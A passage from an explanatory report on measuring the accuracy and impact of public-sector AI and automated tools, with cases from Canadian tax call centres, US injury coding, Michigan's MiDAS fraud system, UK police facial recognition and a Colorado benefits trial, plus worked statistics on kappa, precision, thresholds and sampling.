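The choice of questions can greatly change the baseline. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the agency has reported accuracy and call quality of over 87% at its call centres since 2019. But when auditors made 167 calls with general tax questions between February and May 2025, staff answered questions about individual taxes accurately only 17% of the time.

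The auditors also scored 153 recordings of real calls, 51 from each area. Some callers asked general questions, and others asked about their own accounts.

| Share of answers that were accurate | Auditors' test calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
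| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Only about 20% of the calls that staff answer are general, so each percentage for the recorded general questions (the middle column) is probably based on around ten calls. Even so, staff did much better on real callers' questions than on the auditors' questions. On individual taxes, they did better still on account questions, such as how to fix a login error.

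Lenient marking by the agency explains less of the gap than one might expect. The auditors re-marked the calls from a sample of 51 of the agency's own quality evaluations. For individual taxes, the agency had rated 87% of the calls accurate and complete. The auditors rated nearly as many accurate (84%), but only 74% complete. The recordings suggest a similar accuracy rate. If a fifth of individual-tax calls are general, with 50% accuracy, and the rest concern accounts, with 93%, overall accuracy is about 84%. So the 17% and the 87% can both be roughly right, because they cover different questions. A chatbot that answers general questions should be compared with the lower baseline, since it can't see anyone's account.

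The agency's reviewers were too generous in judging completeness. They had passed every business-tax call in the sample, but the auditors found half of them incomplete. In one case, a reviewer had checked only one of the employee's answers and marked the call accurate, although the other answers were wrong.

A low baseline may also reflect how staff are managed more than what they can do. Accuracy and completeness made up only 9% of an employee's performance score, while keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly made up 45%. An agency could try rewarding its staff for correct answers before buying a tool to beat a 17% accuracy rate.

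The auditors also put six questions to chatbots, two from each area. The agency's own chatbot, Charlie, answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five. The result is embarrassing for an official tool, but the sample is very small, and one more mistake would have lowered the public tools' score from 83% to 67%. Charlie was also an older, rule-based program, as Escoto reported for a Saskatchewan news site. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told a parliamentary committee that Charlie held only general personal income tax information, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, so it probably couldn't answer the four questions on benefits and business taxes. This helps explain the low score but does less to excuse the agency, because taxpayers who visit the website don't know which topics Charlie covers.

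The agency moved Charlie to generative AI in November 2025 and reported about 90% accuracy in tests before the release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. The new version may well be far better, but comparing its 90% with the old version's two out of six doesn't measure the improvement, because the agency and the auditors used different questions. To measure it, the agency would have to put the same questions to both versions, and ideally to its phone staff as well.

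### Coding injury reports in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compared software with people before expanding the software's use. Its annual survey of workplace injuries collects short descriptions from employers, which someone has to turn into standard codes. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. The codes record a janitor, a fracture, an arm, a fall from slipping and a floor. A sixth code covers any secondary source of the injury.

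Until the 2014 survey, people did all the coding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then trained a model on many descriptions that staff had coded. In 2014, Alexander Measure, who worked on the project, compared this kind of automated coding with manual coding for the occupation and each aspect of the injury. According to the Bureau's *Note to Reviewer*, the computer's codes were as accurate as those of trained human coders, and sometimes more accurate.

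Even so, for 2014 the Bureau used the model only to assign occupation codes, and only when the model's confidence in a code passed a set threshold. The model assigned 26% of the occupation codes that year, and people did all the other coding. The Bureau added the nature of the injury and the part of the body in 2015. By 2019 it was using the model for all six types of code, and the model assigned about 85% of the codes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*.

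In 2020, staff hand-coded every case that mentioned Covid because the model had not been trained on such cases. The share of codes assigned by the software recovered to about 92% for 2021 and 2022 but fell to 81% for 2023, the latest year in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series. The Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that the 2023 share ranged from 72% for the nature of the injury to 89% for occupation.

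The 2023 drop came from a new version of the injury classification. The Bureau had to convert its old training examples to the new codes, and some had no clear equivalent. Reference answers can go out of date even when nobody made a mistake. An agency that tests a benefits tool on last year's cases has the same problem if the eligibility rules have changed since.

The confidence threshold also complicates any later comparison between the software and people. Once the software handles the descriptions above the threshold, people are left with the strange and badly written ones, and their accuracy will probably fall even if their skill doesn't. To compare the two fairly, the Bureau would have to give both the same random set of descriptions.

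### How reviewers produce reference answers

An expert can usually look up the right answer for a workplace injury or a tax question. Much government work is less clear-cut. Two experienced officials may disagree about whether a claimant had good cause to leave a job, and there may be no single best way to summarise an interview.

One approach is to have an expert panel discuss each case and agree on an answer. This suits hard questions of law or policy, because one member may spot a rule that the others missed. But panels are slow and expensive, and a senior member can sway the rest. Panels also sometimes drop the cases they can't agree on, which makes the test too easy, because those are often the cases a tool would get wrong.

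In blind double review, two people judge each case separately, and neither sees the other's answer or the tool's. A third person settles any disagreements. Hiding the tool's answer matters because a reviewer who has seen a plausible answer is more likely to accept it. The method fails when both reviewers make the same mistake, perhaps because they took the same training course. They agree, so the case never reaches the third person. An agency can estimate how often this happens by sending some agreed cases to the third person.

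Panels and double reviews usually work from the case file, which can be wrong. If a claimant has a job that the agency doesn't know about, any number of experts can read the file and agree on the wrong payment. SNAP's reviewers interview the household again for this reason. In a simulation of AI checks on SNAP cases, Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI could catch a wage that a caseworker had mistyped from a payslip but not income that the applicant had never reported. If an agency scored such a tool against a review of the same files, the review would also miss the unreported income, and the tool would look more accurate than it was.

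Reviewers can assess summaries and letters by ranking them side by side. They see one version by the tool and one by an official, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. People often find this easier than giving a mark out of ten. But a tool that wins 60% of the comparisons may have produced the better of two bad summaries each time. Reviewers may also favour the longer or more fluent text, and they could easily miss an omission unless they first read the original and list the facts any summary must contain.

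### How far reviewers agree

If reviewers often disagree, their answers are an unreliable standard for judging a tool. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but it can overstate their reliability. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 decided claims and mark each decision as right or wrong.

| | Second reviewer marks it wrong | Second reviewer marks it right |
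|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer marks it wrong** | 5 | 5 |
| **First reviewer marks it right** | 5 | 85 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 claims, but they would agree on most of them even if they marked at random, because each marks only 10% of the claims as wrong. The chance that both mark a claim right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that both mark it wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%.

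Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers have used:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.08 ÷ 0.18, which is about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A result of 0.44 is worrying because the purpose of the exercise is to find errors, and the table shows that when the first reviewer finds one, the second agrees only half the time.

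The same rate of agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how common errors are. If each reviewer had marked half of the claims as wrong and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. An agency therefore shouldn't apply one pass mark to every task, and it should publish the full table alongside the kappa. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two reviewers who misread the same rule in the same way can score 1.

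Poor reference answers limit what a test can show. If 5% of them are wrong, a flawless tool will score 95%, and a tool that has learned to reproduce the reviewers' mistakes could score higher. Small differences in score between tools, or between a tool and the staff, mean little when the reviewers disagree on one case in ten.

### Waiting to see what happens

For some tools, the agency can check predictions against what it later learns. If a tool predicts which claims contain errors, investigators can examine the claims to find out. Testers like using later outcomes because they don't depend on an official's opinion of a file, but outcomes take time to arrive and the agency's own actions can change them. If a child welfare tool gives a family a high score, a social worker steps in to help and no harm follows, the score may have been wrong or the help may have worked.

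Worse, agencies often learn the outcome only for the cases they investigate, as HMRC did with its travel-data matches. The hypothetical agency has 5,000 claims with errors, and its tool flags 4,000 of them. If staff investigate only flagged claims, they will find those 4,000 errors and miss the other 1,000. The tool will then appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, because it flagged every known error, but its true sensitivity is 80%. If the agency trains the next version of the tool on those records, the 1,000 missed claims will be treated as correct. Investigators who know that the tool flagged a claim may also search harder for something wrong with it.

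The remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims, whether or not the tool flagged them, and preferably without telling the investigators which ones it flagged. This takes staff time and puts some honest claimants through a check that nothing in their file prompted, so the agency should sample no more claims than it needs to estimate the error rate.

SNAP already does this, so its records are much better for testing a tool than a list of past fraud investigations. Chohlas-Wood used the reviewed cases from 2022 and 2023 to train a model that predicts payment errors, then used the model to rank the reviewed cases from 2024, including cases that nobody had suspected. But the public version of the data leaves out households that reviewers found ineligible, and the state error rates that Chohlas-Wood calculated from it are generally a few percentage points below the official ones. A developer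 who tested a tool only on the public data would not learn how well it catches cases where the state should have paid nothing.

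## Measuring how often and how badly a tool is wrong

Once an agency has its reference answers, it can count a tool's mistakes. Reporting them as a single percentage is riskier, because the same results can produce one percentage that makes the tool look good and another that makes it look very bad.

### The benefit claims in full

The hypothetical agency's tool flags 80% of the 5,000 claims with errors and 10% of the 95,000 correct ones.

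| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the claim** | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| **Tool does not flag it** | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 4,000 ÷ 13,500, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flagged claims contain no error. The tool may still be useful, because staff would expect to find only 675 errors in 13,500 claims picked at random, compared with 4,000 in the claims it flags.

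Overall accuracy is the share of all claims that the tool classifies correctly. Here it is (4,000 + 85,500) ÷ 100,000, or 89.5%. A tool that never flagged anything would score 95% but find no errors. Correct claims dominate the score because they are so common. A supplier who quotes only accuracy for a tool that looks for something rare therefore gives the agency very little information.

Precision has its own weakness because it depends on the base rate. If only 1% of claims contained an error, the same tool would have a precision of about 7%. If 20% did, its precision would be 67%. If an agency redesigned a confusing form and received fewer faulty claims as a result, precision could fall even though the tool was no worse.

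### Moving the threshold

Most predictive tools score each case, and the agency chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct claims.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct claims flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,900 | 57% | 95.6% |
| Current | 4,000 | 1,000 | 9,500 | 30% | 89.5% |
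| Lenient | 4,500 | 500 | 19,000 | 19% | 80.5% |

The strict setting has the best precision and the best accuracy, but it misses half the errors. Moving from strict to current catches another 1,500 errors and flags another 7,600 correct claims, or about five wrong flags for each extra error caught. Moving from current to lenient adds 19 wrong flags for each extra error caught.

Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a flag only prompts a second look or stops a payment. An agency that simply accepts the supplier's default setting lets the supplier make this policy decision.

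One way to make the decision explicit is to give each kind of mistake a weight:

total harm = (false positives × harm of each) + (false negatives × harm of each)

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong flag, the totals are 26,900 for the strict setting, 19,500 for the current one and 24,000 for the lenient one, so the agency should keep the current setting. If a missed error does only three times as much harm, the totals are 9,400, 12,500 and 20,500, and the strict setting is best. Flagging nothing would then total 15,000, which is worse than the current setting but better than the lenient one.

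The weights are guesses, and mistakes of the same kind can do very different amounts of harm. A wrong flag might mean one extra letter for one family and a missed rent payment for another. An agency can account for some of this difference by weighting each mistake by the money involved, but it should also list the worst individual cases, because a few severe mistakes barely change an average. It should set the weights before anyone sees the results, for the same reason it should set its targets then.

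### How many cases to check

The agency won't check all 13,500 flagged claims to find out the tool's precision. It will check a random sample, and the result will be a little off by chance. For a percentage *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a precision of 30% in a sample of 900 flagged claims, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 900), or 3 percentage points. If the agency drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give a precision within 3 points of the true one. To halve the margin, the agency would need four times as many flagged claims.

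A sample that is big enough overall can be far too small for a particular group. Suppose 45 of the 900 claims come from people who needed an interpreter. The margin of error for that group is about 13 points, so a measured precision of 30% could mean a true precision anywhere from 17% to 43%. The agency can narrow the margin by drawing extra cases from the group, but it would need about 900 cases in total from that group to reach 3 points.

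Measuring sensitivity requires reviewing more claims, because it depends on claims that contain an error, and only one in twenty does. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 3 percentage points, the agency needs about 680 such claims, and it would have to review roughly 13,700 randomly selected claims to find them. Many agencies will have to accept a wider margin. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include about 50 with errors and give a margin of 11 points.

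The formula doesn't work when the sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. In that case, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. If a tool makes no mistakes in 300 cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a tool with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 1% error rate would mean about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 cases.

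All these calculations assume a random sample of separate cases. Checking only the first 900 files, or only the cases where somebody complained, can produce an estimate that is badly wrong even though its calculated margin of error is small.

### Where Michigan's 93% comes from

MiDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse claimants of fraud, had very low precision. The commonly cited 93% error rate dates from December 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state had reviewed some of them. The percentage comes from the state's review of 22,427 cases, which found that 20,965 were not fraudulent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). It applied to cases that the computer had decided by itself, according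 to the Associated Press (2017).

The state overturned 93% of these fraud findings on review, so their precision was 7%. This doesn't mean that MiDAS accused 93% of honest claimants. We also can't tell from this figure how much fraud MiDAS missed, because the state reviewed only accusations.

A similar figure, 92%, comes from appeals. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that in February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, so the 92% is a poor guide to the fraud findings that weren't appealed.

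The full review produced a lower figure. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator, or about 70% overall. For fully automated findings, 85% is a better figure than 93% because it covers nearly twice as many cases. The investigators may explain some of the gap between 85% and 44%, but the cases they saw were also different.

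The 93% figure also depends on what the agency counted as wrong. In most of the reversals, the agency found that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than the 93% suggests, but it was very bad at deciding who was dishonest, and people were penalized because of that decision.

Some of the trouble came from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's crude practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's earlier update on cases with some staff involvement, reports that 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged this way. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaged over 13 weeks, that becomes $500 a week, so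 the claimant appears to have been earning while unemployed. The agency reversed fraud findings based on such averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. The agency could therefore reverse a finding for lack of evidence without establishing that the claimant had been honest.

The number of people accused varies between accounts because the accounts count different things.

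| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least 20,000 people | People wrongly accused, apparently taken from the 20,965 cases in the first review, although one person can have several cases |
| Nearly 30,000 people | People flagged in 2014 and 2015 alone, according to federal officials |
| About 40,000 people | The agency's estimate, in May 2017, of everyone involved in roughly 50,000 cases |
| 49,910 people | The agency's final count, in August 2017, of everyone accused, rightly or wrongly |

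The second figure comes from *Levin* (2016), a report by the Detroit radio station WDET. Only the first figure is about wrong accusations, and it does not go past the first review. The agency eventually reversed about 44,000 findings but did not announce how many people they concerned. That number can't be calculated as 93% of 40,000, because the 93% describes a subset of cases and the 40,000 describes people.

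### Thresholds in police facial recognition

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested the software behind these searches in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The database included the volunteer's photograph in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

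| Match threshold | Person is in the database: software finds them | Person is not in the database: software returns somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The first column of percentages shows sensitivity, and the second shows the false positive rate, which corresponds to the 10% of correct claims that the benefits tool flags. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes most of the false positives and lowers sensitivity by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 removes the last few false positives but lowers sensitivity by more than five points.

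The overall rates don't show the large differences between groups. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At 0.90, there were no false positives, but sensitivity began to differ, at 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. The software didn't perform equally well for everyone at any setting in the table, although the stricter settings removed the differences most likely to harm innocent people.

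In a retrospective search, the innocent person at risk is someone in the database who resembles the suspect. Their risk also depends on whose pictures the police submit. When the laboratory recalculated its figures to match the ethnic and gender mix of people arrested in England and Wales, it found that this mix could affect who turned up in the search results more than the software's bias did.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order the next month, after forces complained about losing leads, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, but those figures don't show how many of the lost matches were to the right person. Someone would have had to follow up a sample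 of them to find out.

The laboratory's table can't settle the matter either, because its photographs were generally sharp and well posed, while police often work from CCTV. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts sensitivity at over 99% at the setting police use, a figure that also comes from the good photographs. The Home Office had by then bought a replacement, which it said could run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

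### A test with seven false alerts

The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) covers software that scans passers-by and alerts police when a face matches a watchlist. The testers ran it on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 180,000 faces, 0.17% of the walks by people who were not on it set off a false alert. From the results for this list, the laboratory calculated that a more realistic list of 18,000 would produce a false alert about once in 5,700 walks, but it did not test the smaller list separately.

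At that threshold, the laboratory judged the software equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain them. But there were only seven false alerts, from three people: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. With so few alerts, the test could hardly have detected even a serious difference. The repeated walks add little evidence, because software that misidentifies a person once is likely to misidentify them again.

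More lenient thresholds produced more false alerts and clearer differences between demographic groups. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the differences were statistically significant. The false alert rate was 2.67% for Black women, against 0.52% overall and zero for white subjects. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at that threshold with a watchlist of 18,000. Some of this difference probably persists at 55, but a larger test would be needed to show it. The supplier, Corsight AI (2026), announced that the evaluation had confirmed "consistent results across diverse real-world use cases". A police force that read only the announcement would not learn that the result depended on the threshold.

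A tool with a very low false alert rate can still have poor precision when the base rate is tiny. If 57,000 people walk past the camera, a rate of one in 5,700 gives ten false alerts. With ten wanted people in the crowd, the software would find about nine, and roughly half the alerts would be right. With one wanted person, fewer than one alert in ten would be right. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial by London's railway police in which cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. That is an excellent false alert rate, but the trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests.

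### Which rate should be equal?

An agency that compares groups has to choose which measure to use, because a tool can treat two groups alike by one measure and differently by another. Suppose the 100,000 benefit claimants fall into two groups of 50,000. In group A, 2% of claims contain an error, and in group B 8% do, perhaps because people in group B have irregular earnings that are harder to report. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the claims with errors and 10% of the correct ones.

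| | Claims with an error | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 1,000 | 800 | 4,900 | 14% |
| **Group B** | 4,000 | 3,200 | 4,600 | 41% |

People with correct claims have the same 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group, but a flag in group A is much less likely to be right. If the agency raised the threshold for group A until the precisions matched, people with correct claims would be wrongly flagged more often in group B than in group A. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool that catches the same share of errors in both groups can't have both the same precision and the same false positive rate.

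For a tool that can cost people money, the false positive rate probably deserves the most attention, because it measures the risk to someone who has done nothing wrong. The agency should also publish the underlying counts so others can calculate the rates they care about. A difference between groups in any of these rates is a reason to investigate. It might come from the tool, from poor records about one group, or from a rule that suits one group badly.

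### Tools that write text

A summary or an answer can leave out something important or include something untrue, and a single quality score doesn't distinguish between these errors. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, for example, the 9% of summaries that specialists rejected were "inaccurate or incomplete", so an official can't tell from that figure whether to look for omissions or false statements.

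Reviewers can measure omissions and inventions separately. The omission rate is the share of the essential facts on their list that the summary leaves out. The invention rate is the share of the summary's statements that the original doesn't support. Suppose an interview contains 20 essential facts. One summary gives 18 of them and adds nothing false, while another gives all 20 and invents two more. Each summary has two mistakes, but omissions and inventions call for different remedies, and either could be more dangerous. Reviewers should therefore also grade each mistake by its consequences. A missing date of birth that appears elsewhere in the file matters less than a missing account of torture.

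These tools also give different answers to the same question at different times, so testing each question once isn't enough. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that, for instance, changed the names or reordered the clauses. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

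The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right four times in a row, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Requiring repeated success magnifies small differences between models. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six tries, its single-try score is 83%, but the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct is 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

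Requiring correct answers on all 16 tries is a severe standard, and an agency may not need it. If each claimant asks a chatbot one question, single-try accuracy is the right measure of how many will get a wrong answer. The stricter measure matters for fairness, since two people in the same position ought to get the same answer, and for any process in which one error ruins the result.

Repeating a question can't find every fault, because a model can be consistently wrong. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking variants of a question helps. Among the 12 best models, most families of four variants with a failure had it in just one variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A benefits agency could test its tool in a similar way by asking about the same entitlement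 in the official wording, in everyday language and with a misspelling or two, and then by changing a detail that should change the answer.

These percentages won't apply to benefits advice, because the test used questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try, but they weren't asked the same question six times, so their consistency wasn't measured. An agency that demands consistency from a chatbot should find out how consistent its phone staff are.

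### Checking the automated grader

Eighteen models answering 544 questions six times each produce 58,752 answers, too many for people to mark. Kelly and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each answer with the reference answer. They then used a different model to audit the answers marked wrong, and the audit flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct.

That is reassuring about unfair fails, but the audit did not cover unfair passes, which matter more to an agency deciding whether a tool is safe. Suppose a grader passes 950 of 1,000 answers from a benefits chatbot and fails 50. The chatbot's error rate appears to be 5%. If 4% of the passed answers are wrong, there are another 38 errors, and the true rate is nearly 9%. Somebody has to check a random sample of the passes to discover this.

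The checker should be a person who knows the rules and can't see the grader's verdict. A second model is cheaper and can expose an erratic grader. When Kelly and colleagues had two models classify the causes of wrong answers, they agreed on 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. But people had only spot-checked the labels, and two models can easily make the same mistake. An agency can test the automated grader like any other tool by having people mark a sample of the answers it passed and failed, then counting how many it wrongly passed and how many it wrongly failed. It should repeat this test whenever it changes the grader's instructions or the type of question.

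### Why a benchmark score is no substitute

A supplier may already have test results, but even honestly reported results can't show how the tool will perform on an agency's own cases.

A tool can be less precise in use than in testing partly because developers often test on a set in which the feature they are looking for is much more common than in real life. Otherwise they would need a huge number of cases. Suppose a supplier tests the benefits tool on 5,000 claims with errors and 5,000 correct ones. It flags 4,000 of the claims with errors and 500 of the correct ones, so its precision is 89%. On the agency's claims, where errors are much rarer, its precision is 30%, even though its sensitivity and false positive rate are the same.

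In practice those rates will probably change too, because the agency's cases differ from the supplier's. The agency's claimants may have more irregular incomes, its scans may be worse and its rules may have local exceptions. For this reason, the British testing guidance, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, advises teams to test in conditions that reflect real use.

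Public benchmarks have further limits, some of which Ho and colleagues describe. A benchmark scores fixed outputs, so it doesn't measure how a tool handles a confused claimant's follow-up questions. Leading models score nearly full marks on older benchmarks, which no longer distinguish between them. A technical score also doesn't show whether the tool improves the service, since a faster, more accurate summary is of little value if officials still have to read the whole transcript.

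Australia's *Statement 27* suggests that agencies consider benchmarks for off-the-shelf systems, along with comparisons between competing products. This is a sensible way to cut a list of ten products to three. The agency can then test those three on a few hundred of its own past cases, using reference answers that its own experts have checked.

An agency should keep its test cases from the suppliers. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back the other 432 to keep them out of models' training data. An agency that hands over its whole test set to help a supplier fix the tool will need a new set to check whether the fix worked.

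## Testing a tool in real work with pilots and randomised trials

An accurate tool can leave an agency's decisions no better than before. The hypothetical agency's tool flags 4,000 of the 5,000 claims with errors, but if staff would have caught 3,800 of those anyway, it adds only 200 corrections. Staff must also check 9,500 flagged claims that have no errors. They might ignore correct flags, or spend as long correcting a draft letter as they used to spend writing one. An accuracy test on past cases can't detect any of this, because staff don't use the tool during the test.

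In a medical example from Ho and colleagues, a hospital can establish that a tool accurately picks out patients who would benefit from a treatment without learning whether patients get healthier once doctors have the tool. That also depends on whether doctors follow its advice and whether it fits into their working day. In a table of seven evaluation methods, Ho and colleagues mark only "Pilot testing and RCTs" (randomised controlled trials) as able to measure a tool's causal effects. The other six are benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), impact assessments, audits, routine quality checks and performance measurement. The table overstates the value of pilots, because Ho and colleagues say that measuring cause and effect requires a control group, and an agency can easily run a pilot without one.

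### What each design can show

*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) supplements the Magenta Book, the UK government's manual for evaluating public programmes. The guidance recommends considering a randomised trial first and turning to other designs if a trial isn't feasible or appropriate. Trials are often easier with software than with a new road, because an agency can switch a tool on for some people and not for others.

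| Design | What the agency does | What it can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent running** | Runs the tool on current cases but hides the output from the staff deciding them | How accurate the tool is on today's cases | Nobody uses the output, so its effect on decisions stays unknown |
| **Before-and-after comparison** | Compares results before and after it introduces the tool | Whether results changed | Something else may have changed them |
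| **Comparison group** | Has some staff or cases go without the tool over the same period | Whether the tool's users did better than the others | The two groups may have differed from the start |
| **Randomised trial** | Lets chance decide who or what gets the tool | Whether the tool caused the difference | It needs many cases, and staff may behave differently in a trial |

Silent running is a sensible first step because the tool's mistakes harm nobody, but somebody still has to work out the right answers, including for cases the tool didn't flag.

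Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because agencies rarely change one thing at a time. In one of the guidance's invented examples, a department overhauls its website and adds a chatbot two months later. Users become happier and call the help centre less. The evaluators look at the timing, survey users and interview the web team, and conclude that the chatbot contributed. That may be the best anyone can do after the event, but the department still doesn't know how many calls the chatbot prevented.

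A comparison group helps separate a tool's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. Say an office with a new tool cuts its average time per case from 60 minutes to 50, while a similar office without it goes from 58 to 54. The tool accounts for about 6 of the 10 minutes saved, provided that both offices would otherwise have improved at the same pace. Evaluators call this method difference-in-differences. They can also use a cut-off. If the agency applies the tool only to claims above £5,000, evaluators can compare claims just above that amount with claims just below it, which should be similar in other ways.

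When groups are large, randomising removes the need to argue that they were alike. The guidance describes three ways to do it. An agency can randomly choose who gets the tool, or who gets it first, which suits a gradual rollout. If everyone already has the tool, the agency can randomly choose who receives training or encouragement to use it. Small teams can randomise days or cases instead of people. Twelve officers working for 20 days provide 240 officer-days, half with the tool and half without. But switching back and forth may confuse the officers, and one who picks up an idea from the tool on Monday may well apply that idea on Tuesday when working without the tool.

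Even a good trial can mislead if the agency measures the wrong thing. In another of the guidance's examples, a department randomly gives some grant officers a tool that flags possible fraud. Each group assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers with the tool reject 10% (2,000), and officers without it reject 5% (1,000). The two groups have the same rates of appeals and successful appeals, and the guidance concludes that the tool did not cause officers to reject more legitimate applications.

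That conclusion is wrong. The same rate on twice as many rejections means twice as many successful appeals. If appeals overturned 5% of the rejections in each group, there would be 100 wrongful rejections with the tool and 50 without it, plus any that nobody appealed. The department might still think the tool worthwhile, since most of the extra rejections could be correct. To find out, it should have someone re-check a random sample of decisions from both groups without knowing which officers had the tool.

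### The Colorado trial

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor, which they describe in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

People who claim unemployment benefit have to show, among other things, that they lost or left their job through no fault of their own. An official called an adjudicator reads the claimant's account and the employer's. If the two conflict, or one leaves out something important, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. The researchers watched adjudicators and noticed that many kept a personal collection of questions, which they copied into the case system and edited for each claim. This made drafting the questions seem like an ideal job for a language model.

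The researchers built a tool with two models. The first reads the claim and suggests topics, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses from these topics and can add instructions, and then the second model drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. The researchers made both models by further training Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on past Colorado claims. They could not use the leading commercial models because the claims data had to stay on the state's own secure system. A newer or larger model might well have done better.

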